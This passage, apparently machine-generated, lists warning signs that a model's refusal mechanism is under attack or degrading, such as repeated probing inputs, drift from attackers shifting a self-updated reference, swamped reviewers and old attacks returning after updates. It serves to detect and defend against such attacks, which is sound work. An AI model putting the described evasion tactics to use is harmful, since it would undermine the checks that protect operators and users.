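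- **Near-identical inputs keep getting answers.** An attacker may be repeating a mistake, even though the refusal rate looks normal.
- **Checks of accepted answers find more errors.** This is the most direct evidence of confident mistakes, since they never reach the review queue.
- **Scores drift steadily in one direction.** An attacker may be moving a reference that the system updates from its own recent inputs.
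- **The queue grows, or reviewers miss planted attacks.** The model may still be refusing the right inputs, but nobody is dealing with them properly.
- **Users or staff override the refusals or switch them off.** False alarms, whether accidental or forced, have cost the system their trust.
- **An old attack works again after an update.** The network has lost resistance that it used to have, so operators should rerun every known attack before they release a new version.
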